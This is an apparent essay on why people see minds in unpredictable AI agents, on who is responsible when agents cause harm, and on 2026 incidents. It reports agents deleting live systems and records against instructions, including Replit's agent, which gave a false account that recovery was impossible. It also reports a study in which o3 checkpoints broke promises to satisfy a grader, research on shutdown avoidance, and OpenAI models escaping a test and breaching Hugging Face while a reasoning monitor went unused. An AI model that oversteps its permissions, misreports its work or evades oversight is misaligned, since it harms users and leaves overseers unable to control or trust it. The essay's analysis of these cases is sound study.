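People see more of a mind in machines they can't predict, but there is much less evidence that they then supervise those machines less closely.

The worry is a feedback loop. When an AI agent does something unexpected, the people around it infer that it has a mind and therefore directs itself, so they stop asking who could have prevented the damage. Nobody corrects the cause, and the agent surprises them again. At the accounting firm, the staff would say that the agent "just decided" to delete the client records, and would leave its permissions unchanged.

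### From surprise to a mind

Waytz, Morewedge and colleagues (2010), in *Making Sense by Making Sentient*, tested the first step of this loop. They proposed that people attribute minds to things partly out of "effectance motivation", the desire to understand, predict and control their surroundings. People know a lot about human minds, so they can easily use them as a model for things that puzzle them.

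In a survey of 49 students, those who had more trouble with their computers were more likely to say that the computer seemed to have a mind of its own (a correlation of 0.52). But a computer that often crashes is also annoying, and perhaps old, so the survey can't show that unpredictability was the cause.

An experiment with 32 people avoided this problem by using the same machines in both conditions. Each participant read about 30 robotic gadgets, half described as predictable and half as unpredictable. One gadget was Clocky, a furry alarm clock. In the predictable version, the owner could program Clocky either to run away or to jump on them when they pressed snooze. In the unpredictable version, Clocky did one or the other. Participants then rated how much each gadget had a mind of its own, intentions, free will, consciousness and emotions, and were told to take the questions literally.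 The unpredictable gadgets averaged 2.02 out of 7 and the predictable ones 1.69.

The difference was statistically significant, but both averages were close to the bottom of the scale. The descriptions also varied how much control the owner had. Participants thought they could control the predictable gadgets much better (5.11 against 2.85), so the experiment can't separate the effect of unpredictability from the effect of lacking control.

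Waytz and colleagues also had 55 museum visitors ask a robot on a screen ten yes-or-no questions. The robot gave its answers in random order, saying "yes" five times to some visitors, eight times to others, and twice to the rest. Visitors saw slightly more of a mind in the robot when its answers were evenly split (1.87 out of 5, against 1.57 when it mostly said yes and 1.26 when it mostly said no).

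In another experiment, 63 people watched the same videos of a robot. Some had to predict what it would do next and earned a dollar for each correct prediction. They saw more of a mind in the robot than the others did (2.20 against 1.65 out of 7), so wanting to predict what a machine will do seems to be enough to make people attribute more of a mind to it.

### Does a mind make a machine seem harder to control?

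The final study by Waytz and colleagues fits poorly with the loop. They showed 42 people videos of a puppy, the robot Kismet, Clocky and some moving shapes, and asked each person to think of two of these as humanlike and describe the other two objectively. People felt that they understood and could predict the two they thought of as humanlike better, by about a quarter of a standard deviation.

This fits Dennett's account of the intentional stance. According to *The roles of cognitive dissonance and normative reasoning in attributions of minds*, people who attribute goals to a thing assume that it is rational, predictable and consistent. *The Consequences of Anthropomorphic and Teleological Beliefs in a Global Pandemic* suggests that anthropomorphism and uncertainty may influence each other. If surprise makes people see a mind in a thing, and seeing a mind makes the thing feel less surprising,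 the cycle should tend to settle.

However, the study didn't check whether people's predictions were right, and people can feel able to predict something without predicting it correctly. An engineer who thinks of the AI agent as a careful colleague may feel sure that it will look for a backup, and so not watch it. Perceiving a mind in the agent could then weaken supervision through false confidence, even if nobody believes that the agent is beyond control.

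The loop may also have its steps in the wrong order. *The Impact of Human–Robot Synchronization on Anthropomorphization* describes a hypothesis by Epley and colleagues that unpredictable behaviour makes a thing seem autonomous, and that people then find it easier to attribute other human characteristics to it because autonomy is a human characteristic. Waytz and colleagues mention an experiment by Barrett and Johnson in which people who had no control over moving marbles attributed more intentional agency to them than people who did. In that experiment, the lack of control led people to see agency, whereas the loop requires that seeing agency reduces control.

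A thing can also direct itself and still be under someone's control. Wheeler's *Autonomy* borrows Dennett's point that we can sometimes control a self-controlling thing by controlling the outside factors it responds to. Managers routinely do this with employees. An employee has a mind and keeps many of their reasons private, but a firm can still require a second signature on large payments. Thinking of an AI agent as a kind of employee is therefore no reason to give up on controlling it.

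### Two meanings of "autonomous"

Johnson and Verdicchio argued in 2017 that when people take self-directed machines to be uncontrollable, much of the confusion comes from the word "autonomy", which engineers use for a type of computation. One of their examples was a program that buys shares in the best available company. If two companies tie, one version prompts its owner to choose, while another picks the first alphabetically or picks at random. Engineers would call the second version more autonomous because it determines what to do while it is running, from the data it receives, without human intervention.

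Most other people know autonomy as the human freedom to choose. Johnson and Verdicchio argued that when these people hear a machine called autonomous, they imagine something with a will and interests of its own that no programming could keep under human control.

Johnson and Verdicchio granted that autonomous machines are harder to predict, since their owners usually aren't watching what information the machines take in. But they thought design limits the surprises. Nobody can predict a robot vacuum cleaner's exact path, but everybody knows it won't climb the walls. People chose its sensors, motors and code, and other people decided where to use it. Johnson and Verdicchio called the failure to notice these people and their decisions "sociotechnical blindness".

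Johnson and Verdicchio gave no experimental evidence of what the public hears, though the Corion experiments later showed that people do infer feelings from a description of autonomy. The pair's reassurance about limits is also less convincing now. An AI agent that can run commands on a server can do almost anything its account allows, and no designer has gone through all the possibilities. The agents in the 2026 incidents took actions that nobody had asked for. As Johnson and Verdicchio would point out, somebody had given them the access they used, including access to the accounting firm's records, but an action within a machine's limits can still be outside anyone's control.

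Medsker and Virmani (2026), in *The accountability vacuum*, apply a similar argument to today's AI agents. They call "autonomous behavior" a "terminal explanation" because it seems to account for a failure without identifying anyone responsible. When an agent deletes something, they argue, people defined its permissions, designed its training and authorised its use, and anyone who stops at "it acted autonomously" will overlook those people.

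One of their main examples doesn't quite fit their argument, though. In December 2025, Amazon's coding agent Kiro was supposed to fix a defect in a tool that shows customers their cloud computing costs. Instead, it deleted and rebuilt the live system, which caused a 13-hour outage for customers in mainland China. Amazon attributed this to "user error", because an engineer's permissions had been too broad. Medsker and Virmani object that Amazon should have called it a design failure. They may be right, and Amazon may have ended its inquiry too early, but it blamed a person rather than the machine's will.

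### Seeming opaque, being opaque and being unstoppable

An AI system may seem opaque, its reasons may be impossible to find out, and people may be unable to stop it. Each of these can be true without the others, but someone may confuse them after an accident by saying that nobody knows why the AI did it and nobody could have stopped it. Small changes to the accounting firm's case show how they differ.

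Suppose the vendor had instructed the agent to delete the largest folder that nobody had opened for 90 days. To a client who had never seen this instruction, the deletion would be baffling and the agent would seem opaque. But anyone at the vendor could explain the deletion in a minute, and the engineer could have cancelled it.

Suppose there was no such rule, and the agent's language model picked the folder. The agent printed that the folder was "large and unused", and everyone accepts that explanation. The agent is still opaque, because the printed reason may not be what led the model to issue the command, and nobody has a reliable way to check. But if the server requires the engineer to approve every deletion, the engineer can still stop the agent from deleting the folder.

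Finally, the firm might replace the agent with a three-line script that deletes the oldest folder every Friday at midnight. Everyone at the firm would know exactly what it does and why, but they couldn't stop it once it started, because they would be asleep and it finishes in two seconds. With no backup, they couldn't restore the folder either.

These cases need different remedies: an explanation for the client, better methods of investigation for the language model, and a backup or a delay for the script. A manager who concludes from the client's confusion that the firm could have done nothing has mistaken the client's case for the script's.

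People can also be wrong about whether a situation is beyond repair. Medsker and Virmani describe a 2025 case in which Jason Lemkin was trying out Replit's coding agent. The agent wiped a database with records of more than 1,200 executives, although Lemkin had told it not to touch live data. He asked the agent about recovery and got the reply that restoring the earlier version wouldn't work, but he recovered the data manually. If he had believed that reply, he would have given up control he still had.

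### Two senses of losing control

"Loss of control" can mean that people cannot direct, correct or stop an AI system, or that they have stopped trying. Wheeler draws a related distinction between two kinds of autonomous AI. One is a future superintelligence that generates its own goals, which might conflict with human interests. The other is an existing system, such as a self-driving car or an autonomous weapon, to which people hand over control of a task.

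Wheeler argues that a machine of the first kind would have to form its own plan for its life and revise it in light of experience. This is a much higher bar than the usual criteria for machine autonomy, which Wheeler takes from the philosopher Margaret Boden. Boden considers a machine more autonomous the more its behaviour depends on its own past experience, the more its mechanisms organise themselves without an outside design, and the more it can reflect on those mechanisms and change them. These are all matters of degree, and a machine can have them whether or not somebody else can switch it off.

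In this loop, people lose control of a system because they have stopped trying to control it. This could happen even with the script that runs on Fridays, if the staff had decided that computers lose things from time to time, so it doesn't require a superintelligence or a very autonomous machine. People could also lose control by becoming unable to stop a system, and the two kinds of loss could compound each other. People who have stopped checking what a system does would be slow to notice that they could no longer stop it.

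### What makes people supervise less

In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), users of AI agents gave ordinary reasons for how closely they supervised them: the stakes, the time they had, their interest in the task and their confidence in the AI. One user asked an agent to write some software, checked a few functions and carried on without reading the rest. Others skimmed summaries or approved commands without examining them.

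None of these reasons requires the user to see a mind in the agent, although the user's confidence in the agent might partly depend on seeing one. Some are also sensible, since nobody needs to read every line of a program that doesn't matter. The loss of skill is a slower problem that may be harder to reverse. One participant said "my coding skills are getting rusty because I generate everything from AI". That person may still want to step in but no longer be able to judge when.

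People will sometimes leave a machine running because it asks them to. In an experiment with 106 people, the experimenter told participants to turn off a social robot after a joint task, but when the task ended, the robot asked them not to. A third left it on, and those with more positive attitudes to robots were more likely to. This comes close to what the loop predicts about willingness to intervene, but liking robots isn't the same as seeing a mind in one, and some participants may just have been polite. They also had little to lose by leaving the robot on. An engineer watching an agent delete client records would have a much stronger reason to shut it down, even if it asked to keep running.

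A robot's autonomy can affect people's sense of control in different ways. *The influence of robot autonomy on sense of control and trust* (2026) compared robots whose autonomy helped the participant with robots whose autonomy led to the same outcome anyway. People felt more in control with the same-outcome robots in two experiments, and with the helpful ones in two others. The first pair also included robots that weren't autonomous and robots that behaved randomly, so people's sense of control may depend on what they are comparing a robot with. People's trust in a robot was unrelated to how much control they felt they had.

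Surveys and experiments about policy show little sign that people see self-directed AI as beyond anyone's control and give up on governing it. In the Corion experiments by Pauketat and colleagues, autonomy made no detectable difference to support for restrictive policies. Reading about a sentient AI increased that support in one experiment, reduced it in the next, and made no difference in the largest. Pauketat and colleagues also cite earlier research in which describing a robot as autonomous increased support for halting robotics research, which hardly suggests that people had given up on control.

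*Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) also found that people who fear AI will become uncontrollable tend to want stricter regulation. It used a Bayesian network, a statistical model of how answers to different survey questions depend on each other, to estimate how likely people were to be strongly concerned about AI becoming uncontrollable. The estimate was 59.8% among those who thought current AI regulation was not strict enough and 28.7% among those who thought it was appropriate.

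This evidence is indirect, because the survey figures show only an association and concern fear of uncontrollable AI, whatever the reason for that fear. A person can also want strict laws and expect them to fail. A proper test would give people an AI agent to supervise, vary only how much it seems to have a mind, and count how often they check its work or interrupt it.

### When the opacity is real

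People who call AI systems opaque may be right, because nobody can yet fully explain how a large language model arrives at its output. Medsker and Virmani write that an AI agent's actions emerge from the interaction of its training data, its objectives, its design and the information it receives while running, in ways that no individual fully controls.

Asking the agent for its reasons afterwards may not help because, as Medsker and Virmani warn, the system that caused the harm can make up the explanation. The accounting firm's engineer could use a log of the agent's commands to see when it deleted the folder, but not necessarily why the language model picked that folder.

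Opacity can weaken control because someone who can't tell what an agent is doing may not know when to stop it. According to Medsker and Virmani, people can only really overrule an agent if they know why it proposes an action, what data it used and whether the action can be undone. They also need enough time to think, and the system has to enforce their refusal. For example, an approval button gives little control to an engineer who has two seconds to decide whether an agent may act on a folder they know nothing about.

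But some forms of control work without any explanation of the model's behavior. If the agent's account has no permission to delete the archive, the records are safe from it whatever the model computes. Lemkin's instruction not to touch live data didn't protect the data in this way, because the agent was still able to touch it. If a system really is opaque, that is a reason to set firmer limits, and people who believe it is opaque may be more willing to set them.

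Treating an AI agent as a mere tool is also risky. Medsker and Virmani report that Amazon required two people to approve certain changes, but designed the rule for human engineers and never extended it to an AI agent's decisions. A human engineer who wanted to delete the live system would have needed a colleague's agreement. Amazon's staff may have missed this gap because they thought of Kiro, the AI agent, as just another tool in the engineer's hands. Narrower permissions or a second approver could have prevented the outage, though Medsker and Virmani write that no human could have. They may be right about the moments after the deletion began.

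The intentional stance can help people foresee such dangers. Before giving Kiro access to the live system, somebody could have asked what a determined worker would do if they wanted the defect gone and didn't care how. One of the more obvious answers is to delete everything and start again. Asking this doesn't require believing that Kiro has a mind, and the answer suggests a precaution that people can take. The accounting firm's engineer could have asked the same about an agent whose only goal was to free disk space. Someone who thinks of the agent as only a clean-up tool is less likely to ask, and more likely to give it access to the whole server.

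## Can an AI system act intentionally, and could it be responsible for what it does?

An AI system may well act on something like beliefs and goals, though philosophers disagree about whether that amounts to acting intentionally. Even if it does, acting intentionally isn't enough to make the system responsible for the harm it causes. People can usually be responsible for that harm, because they knew or should have known about the risk when they put the system to use.

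### Intention as the best explanation

In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Christian List (2021) says he thinks that some AI systems are intentional agents, as are companies and many animals, because they meet three conditions. An intentional agent has states that represent how things are (beliefs), states that represent how it would like things to be (desires or goals), and the ability to act on both. Someone who believes there is tea in the kitchen, wants tea and walks to the kitchen meets all three.

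For Dennett, a thing is an intentional system if we can reliably predict its behaviour by treating it as having beliefs and goals. List takes such success only as evidence that the beliefs and goals exist. He first makes this argument about companies, saying that we can't make sense of what some of them do without treating them as agents. He adds that if we can't explain a thing's behaviour without attributing some property to it, we have a provisional reason to think it really has that property, just as physicists have for accepting gravity.

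List (2024) argues in *Can AI systems have free will?* that we should attribute choices to an AI system if it is so complex that we can only practically explain its behavior in terms of goals. List sees no need to do this for a chess program. We could describe the program as wanting to win and choosing the best move, but it works just as well to describe it as a fixed rule that assigns one next position to every position on the board.

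On this test, the script that deletes the accounting firm's oldest folder every Friday has no intentions, because that rule explains everything it does. The AI agent that deleted the client records is a better candidate for having intentions. Nobody can state a simple rule it followed, but "it wanted space and thought the folder was unused" explains both the deletion and the plan it printed.

But it's easy to find an explanation that fits one event, so List also requires that the belief or goal make a difference. The action wouldn't happen without it, and would still happen with it in similar circumstances. The vendor could test this by running the agent on copies of the server, changing only the date when someone last opened the archive. If the agent keeps the archive when someone opened it yesterday, something like the belief "this folder is unused" was probably guiding the agent. If it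 deletes the archive whatever the date, the reason it printed explains very little.

Language models often give inconsistent answers when someone rewords the question, which suggests that they have no stable beliefs. In reply, List cites Levinstein and Herrmann, who argue that an accurate picture of the world may help a model predict text, so whether it has one is largely an empirical matter. List also cites Gurnee and Tegmark, who found parts of language models that tracked places and dates consistently across differently worded prompts. This is decent evidence that the models have something like beliefs, but not that they have goals.

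Under List's test, the AI agent would also seem to lose its status as an agent if researchers found a simple non-intentional explanation of its behavior, which is odd because the system itself would not have changed. Even the chess program is a less clear case than List suggests if Dennett was right that the best chess computers could no longer practically be predicted from the design stance.

### Does intention need consciousness, or something to lose?

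A second group of philosophers sets a higher standard. Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, use as their example of basic agency a bacterium, which keeps adjusting to its surroundings to stay alive. They think current AI systems lack even this kind of agency, because people set the systems' objectives, and the systems have no life to maintain and don't learn from their surroundings as an organism does.

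Basic agency in this sense doesn't require consciousness, since Formosa and colleagues attribute it to bacteria without supposing that bacteria are conscious. Other philosophers also require consciousness or understanding. In John Searle's "Chinese room" thought experiment, a person who knows no Chinese follows a rulebook and produces convincing replies in Chinese without understanding them. Someone persuaded by this example could say that the clean-up agent printed the word "unused" without understanding what it means for a folder to be unused.

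List distinguishes intention from consciousness. We can judge from the outside whether a system pursues goals, but consciousness concerns what it is like to be that system. If intention does need consciousness, then rerunning the agent with different dates can't show whether it deleted the records intentionally, though the vendor would still learn how to predict the agent's behavior.

The case of the deleted records shows a weakness in the argument from outside objectives. The engineer gave the agent its goal of freeing disk space, but an employee given the same instruction also gets the goal from somebody else, and still deletes the folder on purpose. So the argument has to rest on what the agent has at stake. The employee could lose a job, while nothing good or bad happens to the agent whether the disk is full or empty. That difference matters for whether punishing the agent makes sense,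 but it is less clear why a system needs something to lose in order to intend something.

### A useful way of talking

A third position is that words such as "wanted" and "decided" are convenient shorthand for what a machine does and describe nothing real inside it. List replies that one thing can have several correct descriptions. An engineer can describe a computer as electricity flowing through chips, as a series of logical operations, or as a machine running a spreadsheet, and the first description doesn't make the third one false. However, this reply only works if the description in terms of goals predicts what the system will do, since a description that merely sounds apt afterwards is a figure of speech.

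There are good reasons to suspect that it often does no more than that. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (2025) criticised research on AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of goals that a system's developers don't want. They compared this research to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. A chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water bird" when she first saw a swan, and people took this as evidence of real language. The psychologist Herbert Terrace later recorded and counted the signs of another chimpanzee, Nim, and found that Nim's trainers had been prompting him without realising it.

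Summerfield and colleagues see similar mistakes in work on language models:

- Researchers found that models could tell transcripts of tests from ordinary conversations, and concluded that models often know when someone is testing them. But a program that can tell indoor from outdoor photographs doesn't know whether its own computer is indoors.
- Researchers told models both to finish a task and to shut down, and described the models that kept going as avoiding shutdown. A model might waver in the same way between two desserts if it received conflicting instructions about which to recommend, and nobody would be alarmed.

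They also compare a language model to an actor, who can play a gangster convincingly without wanting to hurt anyone. We can't infer how the actor behaves at home from how the character behaves on stage.

On this view, the agent could have written "I will delete the archive folder, since it is large and unused" only because the line suits the part of a helpful assistant. That is another reason to distrust the printed explanation, and a reason not to predict from this one deletion what the agent will do in other jobs. But unlike an actor's pretend actions, the deletion was real. If playing the assistant reliably leads a system to pick commands that serve a goal, the goal helps explain what the system does, whether or not we say it is playing a role.

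Summerfield and colleagues accept that intentional language can be part of a reasonable description, but they want researchers to justify it by counting how often a behaviour occurs and comparing it with a control condition. To call something deception, they would also want evidence that the system keeps an accurate picture of the facts while giving a false account of them.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

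One newer experiment meets several of these demands. AI companies use reinforcement learning, in which an automated grader scores a model's outputs and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A model trained this way might learn to do what its developers intend, or to do whatever it predicts the grader will reward. The two look identical as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend.

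Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate them. The team, from OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, generated thousands of fake memos, articles and other documents about what different parties prefer, and trained copies of a model on them. For example, one copy learned that the grader rewards double quotation marks in computer code while OpenAI's leaders want single ones. Another copy learned the reverse. The researchers then gave both copies ordinary programming tasks and compared their code:

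gap = (share using double quotes when the grader prefers them and the leaders don't) − (share using double quotes when the leaders prefer them and the grader doesn't)

A positive gap means that the model follows the grader's preference. The documents described only what people or graders prefer and never showed an AI system acting on those preferences, so the model had no example to copy. The two parties' preferences had to conflict because, in early trials, models that learned one party's preference often generalized it to the others.

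Højmark and colleagues applied the method to checkpoints (saved copies) from one training run of OpenAI's o3 model. These checkpoints had received no safety training. Later checkpoints sided with the grader more strongly than earlier ones, on average across 14 sets of coding tasks. Behavior changed much less over the training run when the conflict was between other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leaders.

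The next test involved something more serious than quotation marks. The model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain editing tool, then break the promise to finish the task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task, leaders want honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leaders want the task finished |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
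| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint already broke the promise at close to the 87% rate before it saw any documents, so the documents in the first column hardly changed its behaviour, while those in the second nearly stopped it from breaking promises. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports, gave a similar pattern.

These results are good evidence for states that work like beliefs and goals. The model learned something from documents and later used it in a different setting, which is roughly what we expect of a belief. Giving the grader's wishes more weight than the leaders' is roughly how a system with a goal would act. Changing the belief changed the action, as List's account requires. The results also count against the idea that AI systems only pursue objectives people programmed into them, because OpenAI did not intend its model to put the grader first.

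However, Højmark and colleagues can't tell whether the model seeks the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else. They studied a single training run and mostly short programming tasks, and they acknowledge that training on the documents may have changed the models in other ways. Someone who agrees with Summerfield and colleagues could still say that the model was playing the part of an AI system in training. The experiment also didn't measure consciousness, understanding or a stake in the outcome, so someone who thinks intention requires one of these can accept all the results in the table and still deny that the model acted intentionally.

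The experiment is a reason to ask the vendor whether training rewarded the clean-up agent more for finishing tasks than for doing them carefully. If it did, an explanation of the agent's "intention" would have to include the company's choice of rewards. Nothing here shows that the agent had a hidden aim.

### Acting intentionally isn't enough

A bear that steals food from campers acts on purpose, but it would be silly to hold it morally responsible. Formosa and colleagues use this example to separate ordinary agency from moral agency. List makes the same distinction and treats free will as necessary but not sufficient for responsibility.

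In the 2021 paper, List proposes three conditions for being fit to be held responsible:

- **Moral agency.** The agent can judge what is right and wrong, and responds appropriately to those judgements.
- **Knowledge.** The agent has the information it needs to judge its options, or reasonable access to it.
- **Control.** The agent has the control needed to choose between its options.

The clean-up agent arguably meets the last two conditions, since it could have looked for a backup or picked another folder. The first is harder to meet, because List requires the agent's judgement to affect what it does. Language models can explain sensibly why destroying a client's only records would be wrong, but an agent that says this when asked and then deletes the archive anyway doesn't meet the condition.

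Some philosophers think good behaviour alone could never make an AI system morally responsible. Formosa and colleagues report Himma's view that moral deliberation requires consciousness, but they leave room for limited moral agency without it. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge University Press handbook, instead bases the requirement on the purpose of responsibility. A responsible person is a fitting target for praise, anger or punishment, and there is no point in directing these at something they can't affect. The chapter leaves open whether machines might one day feel pain, but finds it absurd to hold today's systems responsible.

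List is more hopeful about future machines and sees no reason in principle why one couldn't qualify. But in 2021 List wrote that a big gap remained between pursuing goals and being a moral agent. So people on different sides of the dispute about intention can agree that the clean-up agent isn't responsible for the lost records. The philosopher Jan Wasserziehr, in *Don't blame AI for its mistakes*, also rejects AI responsibility, out of the familiar worry that holding AI responsible helps companies avoid their own responsibility.

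### The responsibility gap

If the AI agent isn't responsible, perhaps nobody is. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that learning machines would make this a common problem. The argument goes roughly as follows:

1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they know the relevant facts and have suitable control over what happens.
2. With an ordinary machine, somebody usually meets this condition. If you burn down your house while using a candle normally, you are responsible. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is.
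3. A learning machine changes its own rules while it is running, and it has to make mistakes in order to learn.
4. Neither the operator nor the manufacturer can therefore predict or control what it will do in a particular situation.
5. So neither of them is responsible for what it does.

The conclusion that nobody is responsible also requires the premise that the machine itself isn't responsible. Matthias thought society would not realistically give up such machines, and so would have to face the responsibility gap.

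One of Matthias's examples is a lift in an office tower that learns from the movements of its passengers. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the meeting he or she misses as a result costs the company a lot of money. The manufacturer built the lift properly but couldn't have predicted the delay, because the lift had since changed its own settings. But Matthias concedes in a footnote that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without properly advertising the dangers.

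That concession matters because the fourth step is true only of the particular mistake, not of that kind of mistake. Nobody at the software vendor could have predicted that the agent would delete the firm's archive on that particular day, but the vendor could have predicted that, without a backup check, the agent would eventually delete something irreplaceable. The argument works only if responsibility requires people to foresee the particular mistake, and in ordinary life it usually doesn't.

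### Responsibility for taking the risk

*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* makes this reply with the example of a driver with epilepsy who has a seizure at the wheel and seriously injures a cyclist. The driver had no control over the car during the seizure, but knew beforehand that one was possible and chose to drive. The chapter concludes that a person can be responsible for an event they could not control at the time if they helped to cause it, could weigh up the decision, and knew or should have known what might happen. Likewise, an officer who gives a weapon to a child soldier can be responsible for the civilians the child kills.

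This is convincing for the epileptic driver, but the chapter also applies it to anyone who rides in a self-driving car. Every driver knows that driving can injure people, yet we don't normally blame a careful driver for an unavoidable accident. Blame depends on whether the risk was reasonable and what the person did to reduce it. The accounting firm's engineer fails on both counts by letting an agent work on the only copy of the records.

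But suppose everyone had been careful. The vendor tested the agent thoroughly, the firm kept two backups, and the engineer restricted the agent's permissions. The agent still destroyed every copy, by a route no expert had thought of. In this case, *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* accepts that there may be a responsibility gap, since it claims only that lack of control doesn't create one by itself. List also thinks that harm can occur even when all the humans involved were diligent.

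In this rare case, the dispute about intention affects whether there is a gap in responsibility. List thinks that harm by an AI agent, unlike a lightning strike, comes from an agent's actions, and so leaves a gap where we would have blamed a person for the same act. Someone who thinks the agent has no real intentions can reply that the harm was a machine failure, and therefore just bad luck.

### Many hands

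Responsibility can also seem to disappear because so many people share it. In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank off the Belgian coast, killing almost 200 people. List, following Philip Pettit, argues that the company was sloppy from top to bottom but no individual bore enough responsibility for the result, so the company itself should be held responsible. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* argues instead that several individuals were responsible, from the crewman who left the doors open to the ship's designers, and that the difficulty was working out how much each had contributed.

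Both replies help with AI agents. List says that a human can be responsible for what an AI system does by operating it, authorising its use, or designing it. At the accounting firm, these roles belong to the engineer, the managers and the vendor's developers, respectively. The vendor is also a company with its own procedures for deciding what to release, so the clients can hold it responsible even if they never find the developer who left out the backup check.

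List still expects that, in some cases, the humans' shares of the blame will add up to less than we would have assigned to a person who did what the AI system did. That may be too high a standard. An employee who deletes the only copy of the records despite knowing better deserves a lot of blame. If three people each took a small, sensible risk, they may deserve very little, and a smaller total than the employee's doesn't have to mean that any blame is missing.

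### Four gaps instead of one

Finding somebody to blame doesn't give the clients everything they are owed. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) argues that Matthias described only one of four problems. The table shows how each applies to the clean-up agent.

| Gap | What is missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | A person who deserves blame | Everybody has a good excuse, because nobody could have foreseen or prevented the deletion |
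| Moral accountability | People's ability to explain their actions to each other | The engineer can't tell a client why the agent picked the archive |
| Public accountability | Officials' ability to explain decisions to citizens | A tax office uses the agent, and only a private vendor understands how it works |
| Active responsibility | People's awareness of their duty to prevent harm, and the ability and motivation to fulfil it | The vendor's developers care about speed and never ask about backups |

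One of these gaps can exist without the others. In the original story the engineer is clearly to blame, so there is no culpability gap, but the clients may still never learn why the agent chose that folder. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci point out that bureaucracies and companies can produce these gaps without any AI, although opaque systems make them worse.

They criticise "fatalists" such as Matthias for treating the gap as impossible to close, "deflationists" for dismissing it, and people who expect a single technical or legal fix to solve everything. A tool that explains the agent's choices could help the engineer answer the client, for instance, but it wouldn't make the vendor's developers think about backups. They propose designing the whole arrangement, including the people, so that it responds to the relevant human reasons and suits what people can do.

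Active responsibility is the most useful of the four for addressing the worry about people perceiving minds in AI systems, because it applies before anything has gone wrong. A developer who thinks that the agent makes its own decisions may not notice their own duty to limit those decisions. The developer would then have failed even if no harm followed.

### Wanting someone to punish

In 2016 the legal scholar John Danaher described a "retribution gap". When a machine does serious harm, people will still want to punish someone, but there may be nobody who deserves it. This differs from the responsibility gap because it depends on people's desire to punish as well as on who deserves blame. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, following Danaher, warn that people could look for a scapegoat. The engineer is an obvious candidate, like the human operators in Elish's moral crumple zones.

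*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* asks whether having nobody to punish would be so bad. Punishment helps prevent future harm, but a programmer may be able to do that by fixing the system. Punishment also affirms that the victim matters, but a funeral can do that too.

The first point is too optimistic. Fixing the clean-up agent prevents one mistake, but the prospect of blame gives the vendor a reason to look for the next one before it happens. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci warn that people who can regularly avoid blame will have less incentive to make their systems safe. The second point is stronger when everyone really was careful, because then there is no wrongdoing for a punishment to condemn.

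### Conditions for high-stakes use

List would deal with the gap before any harm occurs. Regulators would allow an autonomous AI system in a high-stakes setting only if the system itself, or at least a legal representative, is fit to be held responsible for what it does. Money, guarantees or insurance would have to back that responsibility so that victims could be compensated. Where nobody can build a machine that is fit to be held responsible, List suggests making its owners or operators liable for harm even when they weren't at fault. List also supports an "ethical black box", an idea from Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka. Like a flight recorder, the device would store a system's sensor data and internal states so that investigators could reconstruct its decisions.

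As long as no AI system is a moral agent, the representative has to bear all the responsibility. If the accounting firm's server counted as a high-stakes setting, the vendor or the firm would have to accept full responsibility before the agent could delete anything. The financial requirement matters because a company could otherwise appoint a representative with no money. List's stated aim is to prevent anyone from escaping the consequences of a harmful decision by saying "the algorithm did it".

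Matthias, too, later put more emphasis on companies. An Irish Times interview (2023), published almost twenty years after the original article, reported Matthias's view that closing the responsibility gap means tackling firms such as Google and Apple.

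## Who was held accountable when AI agents were called “rogue” in 2026?

When AI agents broke into other organisations' systems in 2026, news reports often called the agents "rogue", but officials investigated the companies that ran them, mainly OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. What the companies will have to answer for is less clear, because the American inquiries were still open in early November and the European Commission was only preparing to start its own in December.

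The best-known case came in July, when OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit security flaws. The models got out of the test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that Hugging Face went to the police before it knew whose models were responsible. OpenAI didn't know either. On July 17 it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the intruder had affected its data (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). Three days later it found evidence that the intruders were its own agents, and on July 21 it said so publicly.

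### OpenAI, the headlines and the experts

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (August 26, 2026) calls the models' actions "misaligned", meaning they conflicted with the goals of the tasks OpenAI had set. It presents the incident as evidence that capable agents can now "take dangerous actions that no human directed".

Much of the post, though, is about OpenAI's own conduct. The company had tested the models without many of the safeguards its public products have. It had a system for monitoring models' written reasoning but hadn't run it on these tests. It estimates that the current version of that system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models broke into Hugging Face. An OpenAI team had seen warning signs in late May.

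Even OpenAI's explanation traces the models' misbehavior back to the company. OpenAI's training had reinforced elaborate cheating, and the test contained tasks that may have had no solution. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks before the incident, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other during the break-in.

Headlines left all of this out. *The System From Nowhere* (Salvaggio, 2026) quotes headlines in the New York Times and the Washington Post that OpenAI's models "went rogue", and one in Wired that they "escaped containment". The Week's *Rogue AI* (2026) ran under the line "OpenAI technology has a mind of its own", although it quoted a TechCrunch journalist who blamed a "very human mistake".

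All of these headlines name OpenAI, so readers could tell whose models they were, but not what OpenAI had done, such as relaxing the safeguards. Booth's headline in TIME was about as short, but it described the company as the one that "lost control".

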